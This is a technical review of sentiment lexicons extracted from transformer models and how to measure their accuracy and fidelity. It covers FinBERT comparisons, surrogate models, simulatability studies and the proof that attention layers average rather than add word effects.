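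| What the classifiers received | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "neutral") | 0.61 | 0 |
| Four Loughran-McDonald lists | 0.650 | 0.279 |
| Four FinLex lists | 0.630 | 0.188 |
| FinLex with extra lists, such as fraud and risk | 0.701 | 0.400 |
| Frequencies of all words | 0.810 | 0.637 |

The expert lists did slightly better than the four FinLex lists, but neither group did much better than always answering "neutral". Using the frequencies of all words gave a far better result, although these also ignore word order. A classifier that learns from labelled examples which words matter can therefore recover much of what a dictionary misses from the words alone. Part of the gain may come from the ensemble's ability to use combinations of words, which a list of fixed scores can't do.

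Palmer, Roeder and Muntermann (2022), in *Induction of a sentiment dictionary for financial analyst communication*, built a dictionary from analysts' reports on 30 large US companies. They fitted a regression that predicted abnormal stock returns from the words and two-word phrases in each report. They kept the strongest terms, removed by hand those that did not express sentiment, and added suitable Loughran-McDonald words. The result has 206 positive and 182 negative terms, among them phrases such as "raising estimates" and "weaker expected". (The program had removed the "than".)

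The table shows how well each method matched human labels for 1,904 sentences from analysts' reports, and how much of the variation in abnormal returns it explained for 2,737 reports not used to build the dictionary. The label scores are a type of F1 that equals accuracy when every sentence has one label and gets one prediction.

| Method | Match with human labels | Share of variation in returns explained |
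|---|---|---|
| General Inquirer | 0.443 | 0.4% |
| Loughran-McDonald | 0.478 | 2.3% |
| Henry's dictionary for earnings announcements | 0.515 | 3.6% |
| New dictionary | 0.549 | 6.0% |
| New dictionary with a weight for each term | 0.541 | 8.6% |
| FinBERT | 0.757 | 6.5% |

The Loughran-McDonald dictionary is only about five points more accurate than always answering "positive", which would match 43% of the human labels. This is partly because its creators wrote it for annual reports, not analysts' comments. Palmer and colleagues also cite a 2014 study of analysts' reports in which the Loughran-McDonald dictionary was 62% accurate, Henry's much shorter dictionary was 65% accurate, and a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled sentences was 81% accurate.

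The best method depends on the task. The weighted dictionary explained returns better than FinBERT did but was 22 points worse at matching human labels. Some of its weights also conflict with readers' judgements. "Competitive" has a positive weight, yet 48% of the sentences containing it were negative and 30% were positive. "Long" has a negative weight, but the sentences containing it were more often positive. With only 23 and 33 sentences for these two words, chance could explain some of the mismatch.

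The attention-based lexicon of Iwasaki and colleagues, whose source model also learned to predict returns, belongs with the right-hand column of the table. It beat the Loughran-McDonald dictionary on new reports, and using the two together improved the results. Weights taken from attention also did better than existing ways of weighting words. These results don't measure how often the lexicon would agree with a human reader about a sentence, as the XLex tests do. Still, both extracted lexicons were useful additions to the expert dictionary.

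### How far ahead transformers are

FinBERT's accuracy against human labels was 28 points higher than Loughran-McDonald's and 21 points higher than that of the best dictionary in the test. Palmer and colleagues used a version already trained on analysts' reports, so the test text resembled its training data. The new dictionary also came from such reports, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between Loughran-McDonald and FinBERT.

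Mavillonio and colleagues (2026) found the same order on whole news articles. They used a different model, also called FinBERT, to classify each sentence, and combined the results into a score for the article. They compared these scores with two dictionary-based measures. One uses the Economic Lexicon, whose word scores come from people who rated words in economic contexts, so the comparison included a dictionary that was neither outdated nor general-purpose.

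To test which measure was closer to human judgement, 444 paid participants rated 588 of the articles. They earned more when their rating was within one point of the consensus, which discouraged careless answers. The FinBERT scores agreed better with the consensus than the dictionary scores did, and were substantially better at separating positive, neutral and negative articles. The dictionary scores also varied much less from article to article, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.03 against 0.24 for the basic FinBERT score. Because the scales differ, the spread alone doesn't show which measure is better.

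Mavillonio and colleagues write that FinBERT and classifiers built on large language models typically outperform dictionaries on complex or ambiguous financial language. FinBERT is small and old by 2026 standards, so the best current models probably outperform the dictionaries by more than these tests show.

The most relevant comparison for XLex would be with its source model, RoBERTa. Rizinski and colleagues cite an accuracy of 94% for RoBERTa from an earlier survey of financial sentiment tasks, about 20 percentage points above the average for XLex. They do not report RoBERTa's accuracy on their four evaluation sets, so part of the difference may come from easier test sentences in the survey. Even so, XLex seems to have lost much of the accuracy that made RoBERTa a useful source for a lexicon.

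### A fairer comparison

A fair test would report coverage separately from accuracy. On SemEval, the expert dictionary would have 37% coverage and 75% accuracy on the headlines it classified, while XLex would have 100% coverage and 75% accuracy. Readers could then decide how much the unclassified headlines matter. Any accuracy figure for the whole set also needs to use the same default label for texts that either lexicon leaves unclassified.

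To compare the word scores themselves, the researchers should use only texts that both lexicons can classify. On the 129 shared SemEval headlines, the expert dictionary classified 97 correctly and XLex 93. A gap of four headlines could easily be chance, and a test that counts the headlines only one lexicon got right would show how often chance produces a gap that large. More runs on the same headlines don't solve this, because any accidents in how the headlines were selected affect every run. The merged set has a similar problem, since it draws on the same two collections as two of the other sets.

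Each accuracy figure should appear beside the majority baseline for the same texts. The baseline falls from 76% on all SemEval headlines to 58% on the 129 shared ones, so an accuracy of 75% is poor on the full set but good on the shared headlines. MCC is easier to compare across sets with different baselines, and counts of right and wrong answers for each label let readers calculate other measures.

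The test texts should include neutral sentences in roughly the proportion users will encounter. XLex would then need a threshold for how close to zero a score must be to count as neutral. The researchers should choose this threshold, the coefficients and the lexicon version using one set of labelled sentences, and report results on another. They should split the two sets by date or company rather than at random.

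The same table should also report the accuracy of the source model and of a simple classifier trained on word frequencies, both tested on the same sentences. The simple classifier should be included because anyone with enough labelled sentences to fine-tune a transformer could train one in minutes and use its word weights without having to extract them.

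## Testing whether the lexicon gives the model's answers

A lexicon that classifies well can still give different answers from its source model, so fidelity needs its own test. The analyst takes texts not used to build the lexicon, classifies them with both the source model and the lexicon, and compares the answers. Most of this needs no human labels, so the analyst can use thousands of texts of the kind the lexicon will be used on.

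The test texts must be new because a lexicon's scores partly reflect chance features of the sentences they came from. For example, XLex's score for "abet" comes from a single sentence, and the lexicon will probably agree with the model more on that sentence than elsewhere. If the builder also tunes coefficients or a cut-off, the texts used for tuning must be separate from those used in the final test.

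### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), which turns BERT-based models into decision trees, defines fidelity as the share of examples on which the stand-in and the model give the same answer. Suppose that a model and a lexicon classify 100 texts as follows:

| | Lexicon: positive | Lexicon: negative | Total |
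|---|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Model: negative | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The lexicon and the model agree on 60 positives and 15 negatives, so the agreement rate is 75%. That is only five percentage points better than a program that always answered "positive", which would agree with the model on 70%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two unrelated classifiers would reach if they used each label as often as these two do:

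κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated classifiers would both answer "positive" on 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the texts and both answer "negative" on 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. The lexicon has covered a little over a third of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. The program that always answers "positive" gets a kappa of zero. (The measure that Klein and colleagues study uses the same formula, but applies it to whether each classifier is right instead of to the labels themselves.)

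In the table, the lexicon reproduces 60 of the model's 70 positive answers but only 15 of its 30 negative ones, so it would be a poor guide to why the model classifies texts as negative. Part of the problem is that the lexicon gives too many positive answers, 75 against the model's 70. With that many, it could match the model on at most 95 of the 100 texts, and kappa could not exceed 0.875, however good the word scores were. Moving the cut-off slightly above zero might fix this without changing any word's score.

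A hundred texts are too few to estimate this kappa precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.59. With 1,000 texts in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.31 to 0.44.

The analyst also has to decide how to score texts for which the lexicon has no answer. If the lexicon will replace the model, a missing answer should count as a failure to reproduce the model's answer. If people will only use the lexicon to explain the texts it covers, the analyst can measure agreement on those texts and report what share of all the texts they make up.

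### How close the scores are

An agreement rate treats a narrow decision and an emphatic one alike. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the same label. To test whether the lexicon also reproduces the strength of the model's answers, the analyst can measure how much of the variance in the model's log odds it explains:

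R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here y is the model's log odds for a text, ŷ is the lexicon's prediction of y, ȳ is the average of y, and the sums are over the test texts. A value of 1 means the predictions match exactly, and 0 means the lexicon does no better than predicting ȳ for every text.

A lexicon's sums are usually on a different scale from log odds. XLex gives a typical headline a score of a few hundredths, while log odds of 2 or 3 are common. The analyst therefore first uses texts outside the test set to fit a straight line, ŷ = a + b · S, where S is the lexicon's sum and ŷ is the predicted log odds. The constant a also supplies the missing base value.

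The following invented figures show how much the label can hide:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Agreement | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's log odds | +4 | +1 | −1 | −4 | | |
| Lexicon A | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 100% | 0.94 |
| Lexicon B | +1 | +4 | −4 | −1 | 100% | −0.06 |

Both lexicons give the model's label every time, but Lexicon B predicts the model's scores slightly worse than always guessing their average would, because it treats the model's narrow decisions as emphatic ones and vice versa. Its word scores would be a bad description of what influences the model's decisions.

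Published measures of fidelity differ in whether a higher or lower score is better, so it helps to check each one. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which condenses many explanations of single cases into a few general ones, defines fidelity as the average difference between the stand-in's output and the model's, so lower is better. Burger uses a similar measure, the mean squared difference between the two probabilities, and calls it a fidelity loss.

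The result depends on which texts the test uses. Burger trained a small neural network on artificial data with two features and chose 50 points near its decision boundary. Around each point he fitted a simple model to approximate the network, much as LIME does. The mean squared difference between the simple models and the network was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a point but 0.109 close to the point itself. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a constant guess, the simple models scored 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 close to the point.

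*AtomEx* (2026), which builds simple scorecards to imitate image classifiers, found a similar pattern. The scorecards agreed with the classifier 99% to 100% of the time when it firmly rejected a category, as it did for most of the test images. Agreement fell to between 51% and 80% for rejected images nearer the decision boundary, though there were only 18 such images. The headline figure of 99% therefore applies mainly to images that had little to do with the category.

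A sentiment test made up of glowing and furious reviews would overstate how well a lexicon matches the model's decisions. The analyst should report agreement separately for texts on which the model's log odds are between −1 and +1 (probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73), because people are most likely to ask for an explanation of these decisions.

### The texts the model gets wrong

One part of the test does need human labels. An auditor often wants to know why a model makes mistakes, and a lexicon can help only if it makes the same ones. Suppose that a model classifies 90 of 100 texts correctly, and that two lexicons each agree with it on 75:

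| | Agreement on the model's 90 correct answers | Agreement on its 10 errors | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon C | 72 | 3 | 75% | 79% |
| Lexicon D | 67 | 8 | 75% | 69% |

Lexicon D is more useful to the auditor than Lexicon C, even though it would rank last on accuracy, because its word scores give the model's answer on eight of the ten errors.

Agreement on errors needs a baseline too. Texts that a transformer misclassifies are often hard for any classifier, so a lexicon with no connection to the model will share some of its errors. The analyst can measure this overlap by checking how often the Loughran-McDonald dictionary, or a lexicon from a different model, gives the source model's wrong answer on the same texts. Only agreement above that rate is evidence that the extracted lexicon contains information from this particular model. The test also needs a lot of labelled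 text, since a model with 94% accuracy makes only 60 errors in 1,000 texts.

### The missing comparison for XLex

Rizinski and colleagues do not report any of these measures. Their results tables compare the lexicons with human labels, not with RoBERTa's answers.

Accuracy limits how often XLex and RoBERTa can agree. Rizinski and colleagues cite an accuracy of 94% for RoBERTa from an earlier survey. If RoBERTa were that accurate on the evaluation sentences, XLex, with an average accuracy of 72.7%, would agree with it on between 66.7% and 78.7% of them. A program that always answered "positive" would agree with RoBERTa on between 71.5% and 83.5%. XLex could therefore agree with its source model less often than a program that ignores the text.

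The researchers ran RoBERTa on 1,542 of the evaluation sentences to measure its speed. With little extra work, they could have saved its answers and compared them with the lexicon's.

### A linear model trained on the source model's outputs

Even a complete set of fidelity figures doesn't show how close a lexicon comes to the best possible word list. An R² of 0.5 might be the most that fixed word scores can achieve on those texts, or it might result from a poor extraction method. To tell these apart, every extracted lexicon should be compared with a linear imitator, a linear model trained to predict the source model's outputs from the words in each text.

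The analyst runs the source model on a large collection of texts, records the log odds f(t) for each text t, and finds the constant c and the word scores s(w) that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ [ f(t) − c − Σ s(w) · count(w, t) ]²

The outer sum runs over the texts and the inner sum over the words. The resulting model is additive, so it is a sentiment lexicon plus a constant. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) describes the general approach, in which a simpler model is trained to mimic a complex one and is used to explain it if its fidelity is high enough.

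The imitator has the smallest squared error on its training texts of any list that scores the same words, because the analyst chooses the best fit from every possible set of scores, including the averaged SHAP values. It may not have the smallest error on new texts. If there are more words than texts, the imitator may fit its training texts perfectly and do badly on everything else. Analysts usually prevent this by penalizing large scores, which slightly worsens the fit on the training texts to improve it on new ones.

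The phrase "not good" shows how the two kinds of list differ. In the invented example from earlier, the model's log odds are +2 for "good", −0.4 for "not" and −1.5 for "not good". Suppose the training collection has eight texts that read "good" and two that read "not good". The Shapley value of "good" is +2 in the first eight texts and +0.45 in the other two, so its average over all ten is +1.69. The average for "not" is −1.95. A linear imitator with its constant fixed at zero gives "good" a weight of +2 and "not" a weight of −3.5.

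| Text | Model | Averaged Shapley values | Linear imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" (eight training texts) | +2 | +1.69 | +2 |
| "not good" (two training texts) | −1.5 | −0.26 | −1.5 |
| "not" (new text) | −0.4 | −1.95 | −3.5 |

The imitator matches the model exactly on all ten training texts, while the averaged list scores "not good" as barely negative. But in those texts "not" appears only in front of "good", and on a text where "not" appears without "good", the imitator's error is twice as large as the list's. A fair comparison therefore requires new texts and an imitator trained on the same collection that supplied the SHAP values.

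If the averaged list does almost as well as the imitator there, averaging has lost little of what fixed word scores can reproduce. If it does much worse, fixed word scores could have reproduced more of the model's behaviour than the averaged list does. The remaining gap between the imitator and the model is mostly due to context, which no list of fixed scores can capture.

The imitator also takes far less computing time to build, because the source model only has to classify each sentence once. For the Nasdaq sentences, that would have taken under four minutes instead of the 23 hours SHAP took.

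Averaged attribution scores still have an advantage over a linear imitator when words always occur together. If "broken" and "refund" do so in the training texts, the imitator cannot separate their effects, because every way of dividing the score between them fits equally well. SHAP separates them by running the model on versions of a text that contain one word without the other. A list of averaged SHAP values can therefore have lower fidelity than the imitator and still be more faithful about particular words.

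### Measuring fidelity before interpreting a stand-in

Some recent studies check fidelity before they interpret anything. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) trained six DeBERTa models to score school essays, one for each combination of three writing tasks and two qualities, Expression and Conventions (grammar and mechanics), with about 12,700 essays per task. They then described every essay by 61 measurable features, such as sentence length and vocabulary overlap between neighbouring sentences, and tried four ways of predicting DeBERTa's score from these features.

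Three of the methods combined the features into a few group scores and took a weighted sum of those scores. The fourth was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent thresholds and combinations of features.

| Stand-in | Share of variance in DeBERTa's scores explained |
|---|---|
| Groups based on theories of writing | 33–57% |
| Groups of correlated features | 26–55% |
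| Factors from a statistical analysis | 43–86% |
| Random forest | 81–95% |

The figures for the random forest come from essays it had not trained on, while the other three come from the essays used to fit them, so the real gap is probably larger. Hemenway and Wolfe interpreted only the random forest. The groups based on writing theory would have been easier to explain to teachers, but would have left roughly half of the variation in DeBERTa's scores unexplained. The researchers separately reported DeBERTa's agreement with human markers, which ranged from about 0.78 to 0.89 on a version of kappa.

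The experiment doesn't show that additive stand-ins necessarily do badly. Hemenway and Wolfe note that the simpler methods may have lost information by grouping the features. The four methods tested did not include a linear model with a separate weight for each of the 61 features, which would be the counterpart of a linear imitator.

For Conventions, the features that mattered most to the random forest were measures of cohesion and completeness. Features that the researchers had matched to the marking criteria for Conventions, such as grammar and usage, accounted for only 12% to 18% of the importance of the top 15. DeBERTa may be giving higher Conventions scores to well-developed essays when it is supposed to be marking grammar. Alternatively, the grammar measures may be too crude, or the matching may have left out relevant features. The random forest's high fidelity to DeBERTa doesn't show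 which explanation is right. Adding grammatical mistakes to some essays and scoring them again would be a more direct test.

Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, built a stand-in for large language models that classify text. Their system, ProtoSurE, splits a text into sentences and uses a neural network to compare each one with a set of typical sentences, called prototypes. In their illustration, the sentence "The staff were incredibly helpful" has a similarity of 0.88 to a prototype about service, whose weight for the positive class is 0.80, so it adds 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.70 to the positive score. Like a lexicon, ProtoSurE adds up scores to get a total for the text, but it scores whole sentences instead of words, so it can treat "not good" as a unit.

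ProtoSurE learns from the language model's answers and needs no human labels. Its answers matched those of four open models on 89.6% of texts on average. Wei and colleagues call this figure "accuracy", although it measures fidelity to the models. On IMDb film reviews, agreement was 93.5% with Llama-3.1-8B and 95.6% with Qwen2.5-7B. On encyclopedia entries sorted by topic, it fell to 70.2% with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Training on only 128 hotel reviews produced 96.5% agreement with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98.4% for 1,024 reviews.

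These rates are not corrected for chance, and ProtoSurE is less transparent than a word list because a neural network computes the similarities. Still, the rates provide a benchmark for extracted lexicons. A lexicon that agrees with its source model on 75% of reviews is a much weaker stand-in for the model than an existing surrogate.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest affected the language model's answers. When they removed the top-ranked sentence from IMDb reviews, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer only 5.1% of the time, although ProtoSurE agreed with it on 95.6% of reviews. Removing SHAP's top sentence changed the answer even less often, 2.3% of the time. The rankings could still be right, because a review with ten complaints stays negative without the worst one. But the low figures show that agreement on whole texts is weak evidence of how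 much any one part matters.

### Whether people can use the scores

A word list might also teach people how a model behaves. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested this with a linear model trained to imitate BERT. BERT had learned to detect deception rather than sentiment, by telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones that people had written for research. The researchers chose this task because people do little better than guessing (about 60% correct, against 89.8% for BERT), so participants would have few opinions of their own to rely on.

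The researchers trained the imitator on BERT's answers to about 13,700 additional hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. It gave the same answer as BERT on 88.2% of them, but may agree less often on reviews it wasn't trained on.

The study had 173 participants, with about 25 in each group. Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. They first guessed BERT's answer, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower BERT's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. BERT's answer and confidence updated as they typed. On the training reviews, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an explanation method rated as important. One group saw the imitator's highlights together with 40 cue words, the 20 with the largest weights for each class. Nobody saw explanations on the test reviews.

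| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of BERT's answer | Average fall in BERT's confidence at test (points) | Answers changed at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Linear imitator | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Linear imitator and cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

LIME and integrated gradients, which explain one text at a time, did not help participants lower BERT's confidence at test. Integrated gradients did help during training, while the highlights were on the screen. The imitator's weights worked better, but most of the improvement came from the cue words. The group that saw the cue words lowered BERT's confidence by an estimated 14.3 points more than the group without explanations (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 19.9). The imitator's highlights alone gave an estimated gain of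 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7), which could be due to chance.

This is encouraging for word lists, since a list of fixed weights helped people learn something about BERT that they could use on new reviews. But it doesn't show that a linear imitator is better than a list of averaged attribution scores, because no group saw the words with the highest average LIME or integrated-gradients scores. The advantage may come from having any general list.

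No explanation reliably helped participants predict BERT's answers. In a separate experiment with a logistic regression on word frequencies, highlights did not reliably help either, even though they showed the model's actual weights and were therefore perfectly faithful. Participants correctly predicted 54.5% of the model's answers with the highlights and 53.1% without them.

To predict the model's answer, a person has to add up the effects of all the words in a review, but to lower its confidence they need only one or two words that reliably push it the other way. A program can do the addition, and the imitator matched BERT on 88.2% of its reviews, while the people who had studied the imitator's weights reached at most about 60%. A high-fidelity lexicon is therefore useful for prediction if the user runs it as a program, but reading it is not enough.

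### Other studies of prediction

Simulatability is the ability to predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answer to a text. In counterfactual simulation, they see the model's answer to one text and predict its answer to an altered version.

Arora and colleagues review earlier experiments with similar results. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found that none clearly helped people predict a text classifier's answers to new texts. Their participants had trouble remembering what they learned in training, so Arora and colleagues mixed the test reviews in with the training reviews. In a study of house-price models, people could predict the output of a linear model with two features but not one with eight. A sentence of ordinary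 length often contains more than eight words from a large lexicon.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people predict a sentiment classifier's answers to new sentences. The classifier is itself a word list, based on the general-purpose lexicon SentiWordNet. It handled negation badly, calling "Wasn't good..." positive but "I do not like it!" negative. Before predicting, everyone saw 20 short restaurant reviews with the classifier's answers, half of them wrong. Some participants also saw how important each word was, as a heatmap over the text or a bar chart.

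Participants found the classifier more predictable with heatmaps than with bar charts, but the display format had no significant effect on how many of their predictions were correct. In other groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. Those participants made more wrong predictions but did not find the classifier any less predictable. People who trusted the system more tended to predict it less well. The displays showed how important a word was but not whether it counted as positive or negative. A lexicon would have supplied that information, which might have helped.

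Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. They asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. Reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The questions were factual, so the figures do not apply directly to sentiment, but they are a reason to doubt users' reports that a lexicon has helped them understand a model.

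Studies with people are slow, so some researchers use language models as substitute participants. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the substitute's prediction matched the person's only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that such simulators can bypass the explanations. This would be a serious problem with sentiment, because a language model can usually classify a review as negative without using the word scores. Running the lexicon itself avoids the problem, because its predictions depend only on those scores.

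### Editing one word at a time

Arora's participants tested individual words by changing them and watching BERT's confidence. A program can do this systematically for an extracted lexicon. It takes a text t, makes an edited version t′ that differs in one word, and compares two changes:

Model's change: f(t′) − f(t)

Lexicon's change: b · [S(t′) − S(t)]

Here f is the model's log odds, S is the lexicon's sum and b is the slope that converts the sum to log odds. Deleting a word w changes S by −s(w), inserting it changes S by +s(w), and replacing it with a word v changes S by s(v) − s(w). The constants cancel, so the model's base value does not affect this test. Over many words and texts, the analyst can report how often the change in f has the same sign as b times the change in S, how strongly the two correlate and how far apart they typically are.

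Deleting words from a text can expose mistakes in the lexicon that agreement rates miss. For example, a lexicon might put the whole negative score on "broken" when the model responds only to "refund". Deleting "broken" then changes the lexicon's sum but not the model's output, and deleting "refund" does the reverse.

The edits should include words that are missing from the lexicon, such as "up" and "no" in XLex, for which it predicts no change. If deleting them often changes RoBERTa's output more than deleting a typical listed word does, XLex's filters have removed part of the explanation. The test should also include words with scores near zero, because a lexicon can score "excellent" and "terrible" correctly and still be wrong about the words in between.

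Deletion is the easiest edit but the least trustworthy because, as with masking, the model may be reacting to the gap. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that measures based on repeated masking could differ greatly between versions of the same text classifier, with no consistent pattern across datasets. In one of its examples, BERT classified a report about a "recall vote" in Venezuela as world news. The label changed to business news when a marker for an unknown word replaced "vote", but it changed in the same way when "election" replaced "vote". The decision was so close that almost any edit might have changed it, so the new label is weak evidence that "vote" was important. Comparing log odds instead of labels reduces this problem, because it shows how much the model's output changed.

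Replacing one word with another keeps the text natural and is the better test for a lexicon built with SHAP. In XLex, "power" scores about +0.039 and "bank" about +0.017, so replacing "power" with "bank" lowers the lexicon's sum by about 0.022 in any sentence. The analyst can make this replacement in a few hundred sentences where both words make sense and check whether, and by how much, RoBERTa's log odds also fall. Inserting a word works best when the word fits almost anywhere, as "profitable" does before "company".

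The analyst should report both the average change and the changes in single sentences, because a lexicon score can match the average and still be far from the change in every sentence. Suppose the lexicon predicts that a replacement will lower the log odds by 0.8, and the model's actual changes in five sentences are −2.1, −1.7, −0.1, 0 and −0.1. The average is −0.8, so the score correctly summarizes the word's effect across these sentences, but it is off by at least 0.7 for each one.

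## What one fixed score per word leaves out

A lexicon builder averages a word's attribution scores from many texts into one score, and the lexicon classifies a new text by adding up its words' scores. Averaging hides that the same word can raise the model's output in one text and lower it in another. Because attention averages words instead of summing them, adding up the scores also gives the wrong strength for the transformer's output.

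### Why a transformer does not add up words

If a lexicon gives "great" a score of 3, it scores "great great" 6 and "great great great" 9. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a simplified transformer cannot behave like this, whatever its parameters.

The proof begins with a single layer. At the token where the model reads off its answer (the first token in BERT, the last in GPT-2), the layer computes an attention output:

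attention output = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Each x is a vector computed from one token, and each a is that token's attention weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the attention output is a weighted average of the vectors. The rest of the network receives only this average and the original vector of the token it uses to produce the answer.

In a text that consists of k copies of "great", every copy has the same vector x and so gets the same attention weight, 1/k. The attention output is k · (1/k) · x = x, however large k is. The token used for the prediction is also always "great", so the rest of the network receives the same inputs for one copy as for ten and gives the same log odds. In an additive model, each extra copy changes the log odds by the word's score, so an additive model can match this one only if that score is zero.

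Adding layers doesn't help, because after the first layer every copy of "great" again has the same vector, regardless of k, so the same argument applies to the second layer. The argument also holds for several attention heads, for models like GPT-2 in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and for additive models that give a word different scores in different positions. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a model whose output is constant or depends only on the first word.

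### What the proof leaves out

The proof omits positional embeddings, the numbers that real transformers use to mark each token's place in the text. With these embeddings, the copies of "great" have different vectors, so the model could in principle work out how many there are. The proof also treats BERT's classification token as an ordinary word. BERT puts this token before every text, so it never processes a text of identical tokens. If the classification token received the same attention as each word, its share would be 1/2 in a one-word text and 1/3 in a two-word text, which would reveal the length.

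Leemann and colleagues argue that positional embeddings make little difference in practice. They reason that to produce a sum, the layers after attention would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and there are far more possible texts than a network of this size can store answers for. This is not conclusive, because the network could apply one rule to every text, multiplying the average by the length, instead of storing an answer for each.

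Research on counting gives some support to each side. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, independently proved that a transformer cannot count tokens if it has neither positional information nor a rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones. They also proved that, if positional information fades with distance, adding one more copy of the last token changes the model's final vector less and less as the text gets longer. In the language model Gemma 7B, the change was close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits, but few reviews repeat a word that many times.

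Venkatesh (2026) found in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* that the count does exist inside some real models. When asked how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten copies, three of five Llama and Qwen models gave a wrong number, but a linear formula could recover the number of copies from the internal state of all five. In the smallest Llama model, the formula explained more than 99% of the variation at every layer after the token embeddings. In the three models that failed, a later part of the network overwrote the count with a fixed wrong answer. More copies also made the prompt longer, so the formula may have picked up the prompt's length, but that would still be relevant because a model needs the length to turn an average into a sum.

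The proof therefore doesn't settle whether a BERT or RoBERTa classifier can add, and trained models have to be tested.

### Tests on trained models

Leemann and colleagues created artificial reviews from ten words with known scores, such as +1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst". They added up the scores in each review to get its log odds and drew a positive or negative label with the corresponding probability, so an additive model is exactly right for these data. An ordinary neural network without attention learned the rule fairly well, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 did not, even though all three have positional embeddings. Their predicted log odds stayed almost constant for texts with more and more copies of "perfect", and adding layers did not change this.

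In another example, a four-layer BERT model gave log odds of +2.5 for the one-word text "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst". The table compares the model's log odds for two-word texts with the sum and the average of the one-word values.

| Text | BERT's log odds | Sum of single-word outputs | Average of single-word outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "perfect perfect" | +2.5 | +5.0 | +2.5 |
| "worst worst" | −2.5 | −5.2 | −2.6 |
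| "worst perfect" | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

BERT's outputs are close to the average, and far from the sum whenever the two words agree.

This behaviour distorts SHAP scores. If the log odds are 2.5 for any number of copies of a word and 0 for an empty text, each copy's Shapley value is 2.5 in a one-word text, 1.25 in a two-word text and 0.25 in a ten-word text. Leemann and colleagues found this pattern for BERT and GPT-2. The SHAP scores for "perfect" were above its true score of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. A lexicon that averages SHAP scores therefore partly reflects how long and how repetitive its source texts were.

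On more typical texts, however, an additive model can be a good approximation. The researchers drew 10,000 new reviews from the same artificial source and used word counts to fit a linear model to each transformer's outputs. This linear imitator, which serves as a benchmark for extracted lexicons, had a mean squared error between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the transformer. The true log odds in these data have a variance of about 5.6, so if the transformers' outputs varied about as much, the linear model explained at least 90% of the variation.

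The likely reason is that the artificial reviews were similar in length. About 95% of them had between 10 and 20 words, so the sum of the scores was roughly 15 times the average. Real reviews range from a few words to several hundred, so the ratio of the sum to the average varies much more. An analyst who measures how well a lexicon predicts the log odds should therefore also try dividing its sum by the number of words, which may bring the predicted strength closer to the model's.

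### A value and an importance for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose a replacement for the additive model, called SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model). Each word w has a value v(w), which is the output for that word alone, and an importance m(w), which determines how much the word counts when others are present. The output for a text is a weighted average of the values:

F(text) = Σ exp(m(w)) · v(w) / Σ exp(m(w))

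Both sums run over the words of the text. Suppose "great" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, and "the" has 0 for both. The weight of "great" is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the weight of "the" is exp(0), or 1. For the text "the great", the formula gives 7.39 · 3 / (7.39 + 1), or about 2.64.

| Text | SLALOM | Sum of the values |
|---|---|---|
| "great" | 3 | 3 |
| "the great" | 2.64 | 3 |
| "the the the great" | 2.13 | 3 |
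| "great great" | 3 | 6 |

Neutral words dilute the effect of "great" and repetition doesn't strengthen it, while the sum does the reverse in both cases.

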